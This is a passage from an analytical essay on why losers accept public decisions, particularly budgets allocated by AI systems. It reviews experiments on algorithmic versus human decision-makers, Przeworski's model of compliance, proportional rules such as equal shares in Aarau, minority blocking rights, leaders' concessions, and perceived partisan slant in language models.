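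A newer experiment is closer to the ones on workplace decisions. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 Chinese pupils to imagine receiving six out of ten for their maths exercises. Acceptance averaged 4.48 out of 7 for a teacher's mark and 3.47 for an AI system's. Pupils also rated the teacher's mark as fairer, at 3.58 out of 5 compared with 2.99. Unlike Choi and Chao, Zhang, Fan and Qi found a difference in acceptance as well as fairness.

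These numbers are less reliable than they look because the researchers assigned whole classes to the different versions of the story. Only two classes read about a teacher and two about an AI system, so one unusually trusting class, or one with an unpopular teacher, could account for much of the difference.

People's reactions may depend as much on which human the AI is compared with as on the AI itself. Zhang and colleagues point to the trust that pupils build up with a teacher they see every day. Choi and Chao's participants compared AI with an imaginary personnel manager, and knew only that the manager had ten years' experience. People might think an AI system is fair when they compare it with a stranger, but not when they compare it with someone they know and trust. In the invented city, the eastern residents' reaction might depend on what they already think of the council.

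### Real money and real course topics

Most of these participants stood to lose only an imaginary bonus or job. Two experiments with real rewards found that it made little difference whether a person or an AI decided.

Chugunova and Luhan recruited 362 people through the University of Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens worth real money by winning a coin toss, counting zeros and solving a puzzle, tasks meant to represent luck, effort and talent. A human or an algorithm then decided how to divide each pair's tokens. The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The researchers had asked 506 people what a fair division would be, and the algorithm chose among their answers at random, with more popular answers more likely to be chosen. If one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, the algorithm let the earner keep them all about 76 per cent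 of the time and usually split them equally otherwise.

When participants could choose whether a human or an algorithm would decide, they chose the algorithm more than 63 per cent of the time. Fear of bias does not seem to explain this. In some sessions everyone knew which of two paintings the others preferred, a standard way to create weak group loyalties in a laboratory. Participants chose the algorithm 64 per cent of the time in these sessions and 63 per cent in the others. Among people who had reason to fear that the human would favour their partner, the figure was only 65 per cent.

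Yet after seeing the decisions, participants were slightly more satisfied with those made by humans. Across all sessions, they rated their satisfaction with human decisions 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who experienced both human and AI decision-makers rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both satisfaction and fairness. Losing tokens lowered satisfaction ratings by 0.52 points and fairness ratings by 0.72.

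In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants who lost tokens did not react differently to the algorithm than other participants. In Choi and Chao's internship and bonus experiments, replacing the manager with AI narrowed the gap between winners' and losers' fairness ratings by 0.95 and 0.84 points. Chugunova and Luhan's corresponding estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so they could have missed a modest benefit for losers, but probably not one as large as Choi and Chao's.

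Participants most disliked divisions that followed no consistent principle, such as sharing out the tokens people had worked for but letting the lucky keep theirs. These divisions lowered fairness ratings by nearly 1.4 points, about twice as much as losing tokens did. Participants were much more tolerant of a principle they did not share if the decision-maker applied it consistently. Because the algorithm handled each kind of token separately, 12 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 5 per cent of the human ones, though a better algorithm could easily have avoided this.

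Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 courses at a German university, starting in the summer of 2023. Students stated which presentation or project topics they preferred, and their lecturer announced the allocation. In some courses students heard that the lecturer had decided it, and in others that an AI system had, although the actual process was the same. Some also heard that the process was fair.

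Neither piece of information changed how fair students thought the allocation was, how much they trusted the decision-maker, or how satisfied or outraged they felt. All of these depended on how much they liked their topic. The team had expected students to respond worse to AI, especially when they got an unwelcome topic. The team kept collecting data until the results were at least three times as likely under one hypothesis, that the decision-maker mattered or that it didn't, as under the other. The results favored no difference, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find an effect.

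The allocation resembles a budget in that giving one student a popular topic can mean giving another something else. But the stakes were low, some of the lecturers came from a university group interested in using AI, and a familiar lecturer announced the result either way. The researchers add that AI can match topics to preferences better than a person can. If so, AI could raise acceptance by leaving fewer students with a topic they did not want, even if students don't care who decides.

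### Which explanations fit

If people accept losing more readily when an AI decides because they assume it is impartial, reminding them that it can be biased should reduce this effect. Choi and Chao's last experiment offers some support for this. But Chugunova and Luhan's participants did not favor the algorithm more when the human might be biased, and the transparent algorithm in Spain did not comfort losers. Impartiality may matter more before people know the result. In five studies, *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (2025) found that consumers were less averse to algorithms when deciding with someone else than when deciding alone, because they wanted something neutral. They were more likely to use an algorithm when the two partners had different goals. Districts competing for the same money also have different goals, but it is easier to agree to use an algorithm than to accept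 losing once it has decided.

The idea that people blame the decision-maker to protect their self-esteem fits the results for loan and membership applications well. It also fits those for university courses, where a student's topic did not reflect her merit, so she had less reason to prefer a human even after a good result. The same should be true of most budgets. The eastern residents, for example, can be angry about the crossing without feeling personally judged.

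Expecting consistency could make people harsher towards AI. Jones-Jang and Park argue that people expect machines to perform reliably and are more disappointed when they fail. But they also found that people excused AI more because they thought it had less control over the outcome. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, the algorithm made more inconsistent decisions than humans did, but participants did not punish it more for each one.

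The remaining explanation is that people miss being treated as individuals. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pupils' preference for their teacher this way. It might also explain why Chugunova and Luhan's participants were more likely to choose a human if they had earned more than their partner through effort or talent, since they may have expected a person to appreciate the work. But it should matter less in collective decisions. If an algorithm replaces a popular vote, people lose little individual treatment, because a vote doesn't consider each person's circumstances either.

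### How far this applies to a shared budget

The table sorts the experiments by the kind of decision and what was at stake. The years show when the researchers gathered the data or, if that is unknown, when they published.

| Study | Decision | Stakes | How losers reacted to AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo | Collective | Imagined, 2023 | More satisfied, but only with the opaque algorithm |
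| Esch and colleagues | One allocation for a whole course | Real topics, from 2023 | No difference |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Division between two people | Real money, 2022 | Slightly less satisfied, like everyone else |
| Choi and Chao | Individual | Mostly imagined, 2024 | AI seemed fairer |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Individual | Applications, 2022 | Little or no difference |
| Jones-Jang and Park | Individual | Imagined, 2023 | AI seemed less fair |
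| Zhang and colleagues | Individual | Imagined, 2026 | AI seemed less fair and less acceptable |

The clearest differences, in both directions, come from individual decisions that people mostly only imagined. Someone reading a short story about a lost bonus can react to little besides the result and the word "AI". When real money or a real course topic was at stake, the difference was small or absent. The best guess from this evidence is that having AI decide a city budget would affect losers' reactions much less than the loss itself would. The one experiment on a collective political decision is a partial exception, but the size of its effect wasn't reported.

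Most of these experiments describe AI that is weaker than today's. In most of them, participants responded to a description and no AI system decided anything, so better technology would change the results mainly by changing what people think AI is like. Choi and Chao had their first results by May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their explanation depends on people seeing AI as unemotional. They acknowledge that systems that express empathy could weaken that belief, and that sympathetic bad news from a machine might even seem less fair. The two experiments from 2026 did not find the advantage for AI that Choi and Chao found, but neither repeated their design.

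## Losing once and losing every time

In nearly all the experiments so far, people lose only once. In politics, losers can usually expect another vote, and the best-known explanation of why they comply depends on their chance of winning a later one. Under that explanation, people who expect to lose every time have no reason to comply.

### Why losers wait

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Adam Przeworski imagines a government chosen by coin toss. The winners take as much as the constitution allows, leave the rest to the losers, and toss the coin again when their term ends. Governments have no reason to behave well, because their conduct doesn't affect the toss, yet both sides may still keep to the rules. The losers could gain something now by rebelling, but waiting is worth more if they have a good enough chance of winning enough later. The winners may prefer leaving office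 to facing a revolt.

Przeworski's condition is that each side must expect more from continuing than from violent conflict. The formula below, which is not his own, simplifies the loser's half of that condition. W is the value of winning a round, L the value of losing one, and p the chance of winning each later round. R is the total value of resisting now. The discount factor δ is the weight people give to the next round compared with this one, so with a δ of 0.9, a gain in the next round counts for 90 per cent of the same gain in this one.

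A loser who complies gets L now and, on average, pW + (1−p)L in every later round. Because δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1−δ), complying pays if

L + [δ/(1−δ)] × [pW + (1−p)L] ≥ R

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting terms gives L + δp(W−L) ≥ (1−δ)R, and therefore

**p ≥ [(1−δ)R − L] / [δ(W−L)]**

With W = 1, L = 0, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is (0.1 × 3 − 0) / (0.9 × 1), or 0.33. Losers who expect to win at least a third of later rounds do better by complying. If resisting were worth 4, they would need to win 44 per cent of later rounds, and if it were worth 1, 11 per cent. If people still got 0.3 in each round they lost, the threshold would fall to zero, and even those who never won would do at least as well by complying.

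Przeworski offers some evidence that turn-taking matters. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), which draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788, a country's first change of government through an election makes later defeats, and compliance with them, much more likely. These are correlations, and wealth was much more strongly correlated with democratic survival. When Przeworski wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. The school crossing case also differs because the eastern residents would resist through a protest, a lawsuit or a boycott of next year's vote, not an armed rebellion. They would gain far less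 from this than from a successful rebellion, but they also have far less to gain from winning the vote than a party has from winning a national election.

Przeworski doubts that taking part in a vote creates a duty to respect the result, and in 1999 he knew of no evidence that it made people comply. The tax experiment in Trento, where people paid more when they had a say, is a small piece of evidence against him. He thinks voting helps because losers learn from the count how many people would stand against them in a fight. They can't learn this from an algorithm that hides how many people wanted each option. Losers in the Spanish budgeting experiment were happiest with the opaque algorithm, but people who never see that they are outnumbered may overestimate what resisting would achieve.

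### Three defeats in a row

Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, tested repeated losing directly. In early 2019 they asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums, on a shorter wait for divorce, a voting age of 16 and the removal of a constitutional article about women's place in the home. After each vote, respondents read whether the majority had agreed with them. The researchers had assigned these results at random, so each possible sequence of wins and losses contained between 249 and 288 people.

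After the first vote, losers' willingness to accept and comply was 1.79 points lower than winners' on a seven-point scale. That is 0.30 of the scale's range, close to the average of 0.33 in the Swedish experiments. Among people who lost the third vote, one previous loss lowered acceptance, and two lowered it about twice as much.

Judgements of the procedure fell too:

| Losses | Fairness of the process (1–7) | Frustration (0–1) |
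|---|---|---|
| None | 5.82 | 0.08 |
| One | 5.62 | 0.14 |
| Two | 5.31 | 0.25 |
| Three | 5.09 | 0.32 |

Everyone went through the same procedure, so different treatment cannot explain why people who lost three times rated it lower. Kern and her colleagues had expected repeated losers to blame the process, however fair it was, to protect their self-esteem. The experiment fits that account but cannot confirm all of it, because it did not compare a fair procedure with an unfair one. A visibly fair process might slow the decline. Some respondents may also have had reason to doubt the results they read, since half of those who voted for the change to the divorce law in the experiment were told they had lost, and 82 per cent of voters approved the real change a few months later. But the findings were almost the same among people who had read results that clashed with real public opinion.

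The three losses lowered the fairness rating fairly steadily, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.22 points. The researchers had also expected repeated losses to do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but only support for the political system followed that pattern. Compared with people who never lost, those who lost all three votes scored 0.26 points lower on satisfaction with democracy (on a scale from 0 to 10) and 0.70 points lower on political trust (on a scale from 0 to 40). People who lost once or twice showed no clear drop. It may take three defeats to reduce people's support for the system, or a single win may be enough to preserve it.

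These last effects are tiny, though they came from three invented results in one sitting. Real losses affect people's lives, which might make the effects larger, but they are further apart, which gives people time to recover. The three questions were also unrelated, so they didn't create a persistent minority like the eastern residents.

Surveys around real referendums suggest that the effect on procedures also occurs outside the experiment. *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, a study of five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands, found that losers' support for holding referendums fell in nearly all cases, and found little sign that winners' support rose.

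### When the same people lose each time

Suppose a town of 100 voters has €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €10,000 each. Sixty voters always want one kind of project and the other forty always want another. If the town tells an AI system to satisfy as many wishes as possible, it will fund ten projects for the sixty, because each of these pleases 60 people and each alternative pleases only 40. The system can be accurate and unbiased and still give the forty nothing, and better data would only make that outcome more certain.

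Simple majority voting would produce the same budget, so the problem is not unique to AI. But results are harder to predict in ordinary politics, because turnout varies, candidates court the minority and councillors trade support across issues. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains that a working democracy combines predictable rules with unpredictable results, which gives today's losers hope. A fixed objective applied to stable preferences makes the results predictable too. If the city keeps using last year's survey, the results may stay the same even after people change their minds.

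With the values used earlier, the forty voters have a p of zero, so complying is worth nothing to them, while resisting is worth 3. A proportional rule would give them four of the ten projects. Their p would then be 0.4, above the threshold of 0.33, and complying would be worth 3.6.

A group of twenty would win only two projects in ten, so its p would be 0.2, below the threshold of 0.33. But resisting is probably worth less to a smaller group. If R is proportional to the group's size, it is 1.5 for twenty people and their threshold is 0.17, which a p of 0.2 meets. On that assumption, proportional shares work for groups of any size, as long as the projects are cheap enough to divide that way.

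### Giving each voter a share of the money

The method of equal shares is a proportional rule for budgets, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron proposed in 2021. As Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, it gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. In its simplest form, it works like this in the town of 100:

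1. Divide the budget equally, so that each voter holds €1,000.
2. Work out what each supporter of a project would pay if they split its cost. For the majority's projects this is €167, and for the minority's €250.
3. Fund the project with the lowest payment per supporter, and deduct the payments from the supporters' money.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

The majority's projects win first because they cost each supporter less. After six projects, the sixty voters have spent their €60,000. The other forty voters still have €40,000 and buy four projects. If the eastern residents were a fifth of the voters in the invented city, they would control €4.6 million of its €23 million. They could fund the crossing if they agreed on it and it cost no more than that.

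In real votes, if some of a project's supporters run short of money, the others pay more. Where voters distribute points, those who gave a project more points contribute more towards it. Some money is also usually left over. The Swiss city of Aarau handled this with a procedure listed in *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* as "Add1", which gradually raises everyone's notional share until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget.

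Under equal shares, however, voters can't carry unspent money into the next year. A group of eight in the town of 100 would have €8,000 each year and could never afford a €10,000 project. If they could carry the money over, they would have €16,000 in the second year and could fund it.

Rules that take past results into account can also handle decisions made one at a time. Suppose every voter receives one credit before each decision, the side with more credits wins, and the winners together pay 100 credits. A majority of 60 voters wins the first decision against a minority of 40, which leaves the majority with −40 credits. After the next round of credits, the majority has 20 and the minority has 80, so the minority wins. If the two groups keep disagreeing, the majority wins six of the first ten decisions and the minority wins four.

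The outcome depends heavily on the details of the rule. A cruder rule might raise each loser's voting weight by one after every defeat and reset each winner's weight to one. The forty would then lose the first decision, win the second with a weight of two each, and keep alternating with the sixty, winning five decisions out of ten, which is more than their share. Any such rule also gives people a reason to vote for hopeless options to build up weight for a decision they care about. And someone has to record who won and lost, which is hard to combine with a secret ballot.

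### What the losers thought in Aarau

Aarau, a city of about 22,000 people, used equal shares in June 2023 to allocate its first participatory budget, which was roughly 50,000 Swiss francs. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) that 1,703 voters each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the standard method of taking the most popular projects until the money runs out would have funded seven. Five districts got more projects than they would have under the standard method, and none got fewer.

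In surveys before and after the vote, the share of voters who preferred equal shares to the standard method rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45 to 89 per cent. An explanation of the method added only about five percentage points to these shifts. Supporters of the most popular losing project also preferred equal shares and thought it fairer. Losing voters in general liked the method more than winning voters did, and winning voters often preferred the standard method. Some people moved the other way, and they tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and poorly represented among the winners, and to have backed the popular project that lost.

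This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of consent than it appears from the figures. People can prefer a rule without treating its result as binding. Nobody in Aarau lived with a budget chosen by the standard method, so people may have come to like the rule because their city had adopted it. The researchers also helped to design the process they were evaluating. More than half of the projects were funded, so few voters can have lost everything. Equal shares may have worked mainly by giving more people something they wanted, rather than by changing how people take defeat. That explanation would fit better with the Swedish experiments, where outcomes had a large effect.

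A laboratory study by Yang and his colleagues bears more directly on that last point. They showed 180 students in Zurich two budgets for an imaginary programme, one from each method, without at first explaining how either worked. On a five-point scale, students rated the equal-shares budget 3.61 for fairness and the standard one 2.99. They thought the standard budget fairer if it included more of the projects they had voted for, but Yang and his colleagues found no significant link of this kind for equal shares. In the Swedish team's diagram, this would mean that arrow C, from a favourable outcome to perceived fairness, had weakened or disappeared. However, the study may have been too small to detect a modest link, and the students had nothing at stake.

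Equal shares may also limit the damage when AI fills in for missing voters. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models predict ballots from people's personal details and preferences. The models were poor at reproducing individual choices in Aarau, but the winners matched those from the human ballots much more closely under equal shares and another proportional rule than under the standard method. The models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, are several generations old, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes.

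### What the majority gives up

In the town of 100, the majority gets four fewer projects under equal shares than under majority rule, and fewer wishes are satisfied in total. Majority rule gives 60 people ten projects each, which satisfies 600 wishes. Equal shares gives those 60 people six projects each and the other 40 people four each, which satisfies 520.

In Aarau, the most prominent loser was a project called "Wild bees' paradise". It was the third most popular on the ballot, with support from 34 per cent of voters, but it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget. Its supporters could not have paid for it even with their entire shares of the money. The second most popular project lost for the same reason in two Polish towns that used the method in 2023. In Świecie, the project had 24 per cent support and needed 37 per cent of the budget. In Wieliczka, the figures were 9 and 10 per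 cent.

A city that uses equal shares may therefore find it harder to build anything large. Money for a bridge that would help everyone a little may go instead to a dozen projects that each matter a lot to a few people. *Fair voting outcomes with impact and novelty compromises* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) analysed 345 real budget votes and found that the method reduced the impact of several kinds of infrastructure project and increased that of welfare, education and culture projects.

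The usual reply is that popularity alone never entitled a third of the voters to 40 per cent of the budget. Supporters of the bee project could still spend their own shares on other things, and Pournaras and colleagues calculate that the smaller projects funded in place of the two expensive favourites represented 75 per cent of voters, compared with 50 per cent for the favourites. A city can also set aside a separate fund for large works. Przeworski's argument gives the majority a more self-interested reason to share. If fighting would do both sides enough harm, the winners do better by taking less than by provoking the losers to resist. This reason is weakest for the minorities that most need it, those too small or scattered to cause trouble, so the case for giving them their share has to rest on fairness.

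### A right to block

Letting a persistent minority rule out the options it finds worst also protects it. In the formula, this right to block raises L, the value of losing, by limiting how bad a defeat can be, whereas equal shares raises p, the chance of winning.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics of such rights, using how each person ranks the options and which ones each finds acceptable to determine which options a society should consent to. In its basic rule, a group that makes up a fraction s of the voters can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of all the options to it. With ten options, 40 voters out of 100 can block an option they all find unacceptable only if they agree that at least seven others are better, so they can block at most their three worst.

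This protects minorities but lets through options that hardly anyone approves of, because the opposition may be too divided to block them. The team therefore proposes dividing a group's size by the number of voters who approve of the option instead of by the whole electorate. If the other sixty voters approve, the forty have a blocking power of 40/60, or 0.67, and can rule out their six worst options. If the other ninety approve, a group of ten has a power of 10/90, or 0.11, and can rule out only its worst option. The proposal also rules out any option that fewer than half of the voters approve of.

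Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several datasets, including 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, requiring only majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the basic blocking rule let through an answer without majority approval. The adjusted rule avoided both problems, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do. The analysis assumes that people report their views honestly, although a group could gain power by calling merely disappointing options unacceptable. It is also about what a society should consent to, not whether people who actually lose would mind less if they had such a veto.

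### Revising the objective

A city that keeps its AI system could let the public revise the system's objective at regular intervals. One year the system might maximise the number of satisfied wishes, and the next it might favour the poorest districts. Losers could then wait for the next revision, much as losing voters wait for the next election.

But if the town of 100 chooses the objective by majority vote, the sixty can choose one that suits them every time, and p stays at zero. Revision helps the forty only if opinions about objectives divide the town differently from opinions about projects. That is possible, since some of the sixty might want to put poorer streets first even when they would lose out themselves. Otherwise, the two groups would need to share control of the objective. The forty would not have to win an election for this, because a lottery, like Przeworski's coin, could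 let them set the objective 40 per cent of the time.

The time between revisions also matters. In the earlier example, a chance of 0.33 was enough because the losers could win the following year. If an objective lasts four years, they must lose for four years first, so the later gains are worth δ⁴/(1−δ) × p, or 6.56p. To match the 3 they could get by resisting, p must be at least 0.46, so a 40 per cent lottery is not enough. With revision every two years, the threshold falls to 0.37, and the same lottery is enough.

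Another difficulty follows from Przeworski's explanation of why rivals take turns instead of agreeing on a permanent division of the spoils. He argues that no agreement can cover every situation, and that whoever decides the unforeseen cases can use that power to weaken everyone else. An AI system's objective is incomplete in the same way. If the objective is to favour districts in need, someone must still decide what counts as need, which data to use and what to do when two districts tie. If the same officials or the same company made those choices every year, they could keep control of much of the budget even if the public voted regularly on the objective.

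## Institutional trust, party loyalty and what leaders say

People interpret a defeat according to what they already believed about whoever made the decision. An eastern resident who trusts the council can attribute the missing crossing to strong competition from other districts, while her neighbour, who has long suspected the council of favouring the west, takes the same budget as proof that it does.

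### How earlier trust cushions a loss

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, roughly shows how much earlier trust helps. Suppose a fair council would leave the east with nothing in 30 per cent of years, and a biased one in 90 per cent. Each year without a project then triples the odds that the council is biased. A resident who first puts the chance of bias at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) raises it to 25 per cent (3 to 9) after one defeat. A neighbour who starts at 50 per cent raises it to 75. The trusting resident would have to lose three times in a row to become as suspicious as her neighbour is after one loss. People don't calculate like this, but this effect may help to explain why support for the political system fell clearly only after a third defeat in the Irish referendum experiment.

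A candidate's expectations also affect how she should interpret a loss. If she thought she would win a fair count nine times out of ten, she has good reason to wonder about fraud, but if she never expected to win, the loss is almost no evidence of it.

Kuipers (2026), in *Losing candidates trust elections slightly less, but they still back democracy*, found this pattern in Indonesia. His team interviewed 800 candidates for local legislatures three months before, one month before and two months after the February 2024 election. Trust in elections fell by 7.0 per cent among losers and 2.9 per cent among winners. Winners may have lost trust because campaigning had worn them out, so the difference of about four points is the better estimate of the effect of losing. The drop was especially steep among losers who had rated their chances highly, and larger for men and older candidates. Candidates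 with authoritarian personalities or from hardline Islamist parties were no more likely than others to turn against the system.

Even so, 95.9 per cent of the candidates agreed after the election that democracy was the best form of government for Indonesia, with no difference between winners and losers. They had spent months campaigning, so they had more reason than most voters to feel bitter. But the contests were local, and Kuipers expects losers to feel more aggrieved when more is at stake. Officials also counted the votes by hand in each village in front of party witnesses, which made it hard for losers to believe in fraud that nobody had seen.

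*Electoral Losers Revisited* (Esaiasson, 2011) argues that losers generally have enough reasons to keep supporting the system, even if winners have more. *Angry losers?* (Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris, 2026) found that feeling an electoral loss had no detectable effect on anti-democratic attitudes.

### When the losing side's leader concedes

Politicians who lose an election usually tell their supporters that they lost fairly, but they seldom do this after losing an ordinary policy decision. *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* (Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner, 2022) tested whether doing so after a policy loss would help, in three experiments with 4,700 adults in Sweden and Norway.

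Participants imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban begging or, for some in the third experiment, whether to raise road tolls for diesel cars. Some losers learned only the result, while others also learned how the leader of a party on their side had responded. Some of these leaders only complained, expressing disappointment and calling the decision wrong. Others said the same but added a concession. In the generic concession, the leader said that this is what living in a democracy is like. In the specific one, the leader said instead that it had been a fair fight in which both sides could defend their positions.

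The table shows how each message changed losers' ratings of procedural fairness and their willingness to accept the decision, compared with learning only the result. An asterisk marks effects that chance is unlikely to explain. The samples and dates come from the supplement, *How to be civil about political loss* (2020).

| | Sweden, 2017–18 | Norway, 2017 | Norway, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers in the sample | 481 | about 1,280 | 1,394 |
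| Answer scale | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Fairness: complaint | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.22* |
| Fairness: generic concession | +0.88* | +0.35* | +0.30* |
| Fairness: specific concession | not tested | +0.25* | +0.27* |
| Acceptance: complaint | −0.22 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Acceptance: generic concession | +0.13 | +0.29* | +0.16 |
| Acceptance: specific concession | not tested | +0.19 | +0.18 |

Concessions made the procedure seem fairer in all three experiments, with the largest effect in Sweden. Swedish losers who read no message rated the procedure 3.46, those who read the concession about 4.34, and winners 4.79, so the concession closed roughly two thirds of the gap between losers and winners. Yet it made the Swedish losers hardly more willing to accept the ban or comply with it (*S.I. 3 Effects on losers*).

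Acceptance clearly rose only in the first Norwegian experiment, which presented the decision in a short video. The generic concession raised willingness to accept from 3.52 to 3.81 in that experiment, according to *S.I. 6 Effects on losers*. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised acceptance by about 0.02, 0.07 and 0.04 in the three experiments. On average, that is about as much as changing the procedure did in the earlier Swedish experiments, and far less than getting one's way. But a politician can add a sentence to a speech far more easily than a council can hold a referendum.

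In the second Norwegian experiment, a plain complaint also raised losers' fairness ratings, by 0.22, almost as much as either concession (*S.I. 10 Effects on losers*). Losers may simply have liked hearing someone take their side. In the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*, Esaiasson advises leaders to confirm first that the losing camp has a point and only then to remind supporters of the rules. Both concessions in the experiments did this, and it is unclear whether a concession would work without the first step.

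Concessions also seemed to work less well on people who cared about the issue. In the second Norwegian experiment, each of the three messages raised fairness ratings by about a third of a point among people who considered the issue unimportant. Among those who considered it important, the effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 points, and none could be distinguished from zero.

These results also do not mean that complaints are harmless, because the leader in the experiments complained about the decision but never alleged cheating. Supporters learn little about the procedure when a leader calls a decision wrong, since leaders also say this after fair defeats. A concession is more informative because the leader has a motive to complain.

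The effect of a fraud allegation should depend on party loyalty. The resident who puts the chance of bias at 25 per cent after a defeat may believe her leader would allege cheating after half of all rigged defeats but only one fair defeat in twenty. His allegation then multiplies the odds of bias by ten and raises her estimate to 77 per cent. If she thinks he would allege cheating after any defeat, she has no reason to change her estimate. People who trust their leader more than an institution can therefore quickly lose long-standing trust in that institution. The Scandinavian experiments did not test this. They identified the leader by his position on the issue, as the wording in *S.I. 5 Pre-treatment, vignette, post-treatment* shows, and participants may not have felt any loyalty to his party.

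### Two responses to defeat in 2026

The official count of Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October 2026 gave Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva 51.8 per cent of the valid vote, a lead of more than four million votes. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Latin America's Losers Won't Concede* (2026) reports that the losing candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, refused that night to recognise the result and said his side would ask for an annulment. Three days later he called himself the "true president-elect". His father, Jair Bolsonaro, had spent months attacking the electronic voting system before losing in 2022, and his refusal to accept that defeat culminated in the assault on the seat of government in January 2023. Such attacks prepare supporters to reject a later defeat, because those who already suspect the voting system will see the loss as theft.

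The article attributes such refusals across Latin America to close results, social media and movements built around a single candidate, who can lose everything by conceding. It does not attribute them to weak electoral institutions, since the region's electoral authorities are now often among the most professional parts of the state. Running the count well is evidently not enough to make losers accept the result when they gain by rejecting it.

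By contrast, after the Democrats won the United States midterms that November, President Trump told *The New York Times* that he was prepared to accept the results, according to Saul (2026), in *Trump Accepted the Results. Why?* Trump wasn't on the ballot, so he probably had less to lose by conceding than Bolsonaro did. The two cases illustrate how leaders can respond to defeat, but they don't show how far either man's words changed his voters' minds.

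### Losing to a rival group

The institutions discussed so far have been neutral, at least officially, but sometimes the person deciding belongs to the other side. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports two experiments on this, each with 128 students at a Swedish university.

In the first, students imagined working in the Blue department of a company. A manager from the Red department had to choose between them and a Red colleague to lead a valuable project. The scenarios varied in whether co-workers said the manager often or never favoured Red staff, whether the students got a chance to argue their case, and whether they were chosen.

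When the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, a chance to speak raised people's willingness to accept the decision from 5.94 to 6.61 on a seven-point scale. When he had a reputation for bias, it made no clear difference, and acceptance was if anything lower with a chance to speak (6.00) than without one (6.44). Winners also rated the manager higher than losers did, by 1.86 points when he had a reputation for bias and by 0.74 points when he had a reputation for being unbiased.

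In the second experiment, students experienced the situation themselves. They took a bogus test and were told they had a "holistic" way of thinking. The supervisor, who would award a bonus prize to one of two workers, supposedly shared the other worker's "detail-focused" style. Under an unbiased supervisor, being asked for an opinion lowered students' intention to protest from 4.36 to 2.95 out of seven. Under a biased supervisor, their intention to protest fell only from 3.83 to 3.63, which could be due to chance. Losing increased the intention to protest only when the supervisor had a reputation for bias, though this result was weaker and could also be due to chance.

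Ståhl and his co-authors explain the two patterns separately. People who expect bias assume a hearing is for show, so it does not make them feel better treated. They also read an unfavourable result as discrimination, so the result itself seems unfair. People who seem selfish after a loss may therefore be reacting partly to what they believe is unfair.

The evidence that outcomes matter more under a biased authority is more limited than the evidence about hearings, and neither experiment included an authority from the students' own group. Still, if the eastern residents think the council represents only the west, another consultation will probably do little until that belief changes.

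### Which side people think AI is on

Many people in the United States see AI systems as belonging to the other political side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which 10,007 Americans rated answers from 24 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

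Those models have since been replaced, but the lean was still present a year later. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral if the two sides approve of it about equally. It found that the default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. The direction varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative. In local budgeting, the same system could therefore seem hostile to different people from year to year, as the dispute moves from policing to bus lanes, for example.

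Slant can be partly fixed. In the 2025 study, instructing the models to be neutral significantly reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans. But someone has to choose that instruction, and it can be reversed. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of that study's authors, argues that until there are better ways to measure bias, technology executives are in effect left to decide their models' political direction.

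What people hear about an AI also affects how biased they think it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Each belief was one most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data were skewed against their party's views. Others read this together with true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the opposing party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund.

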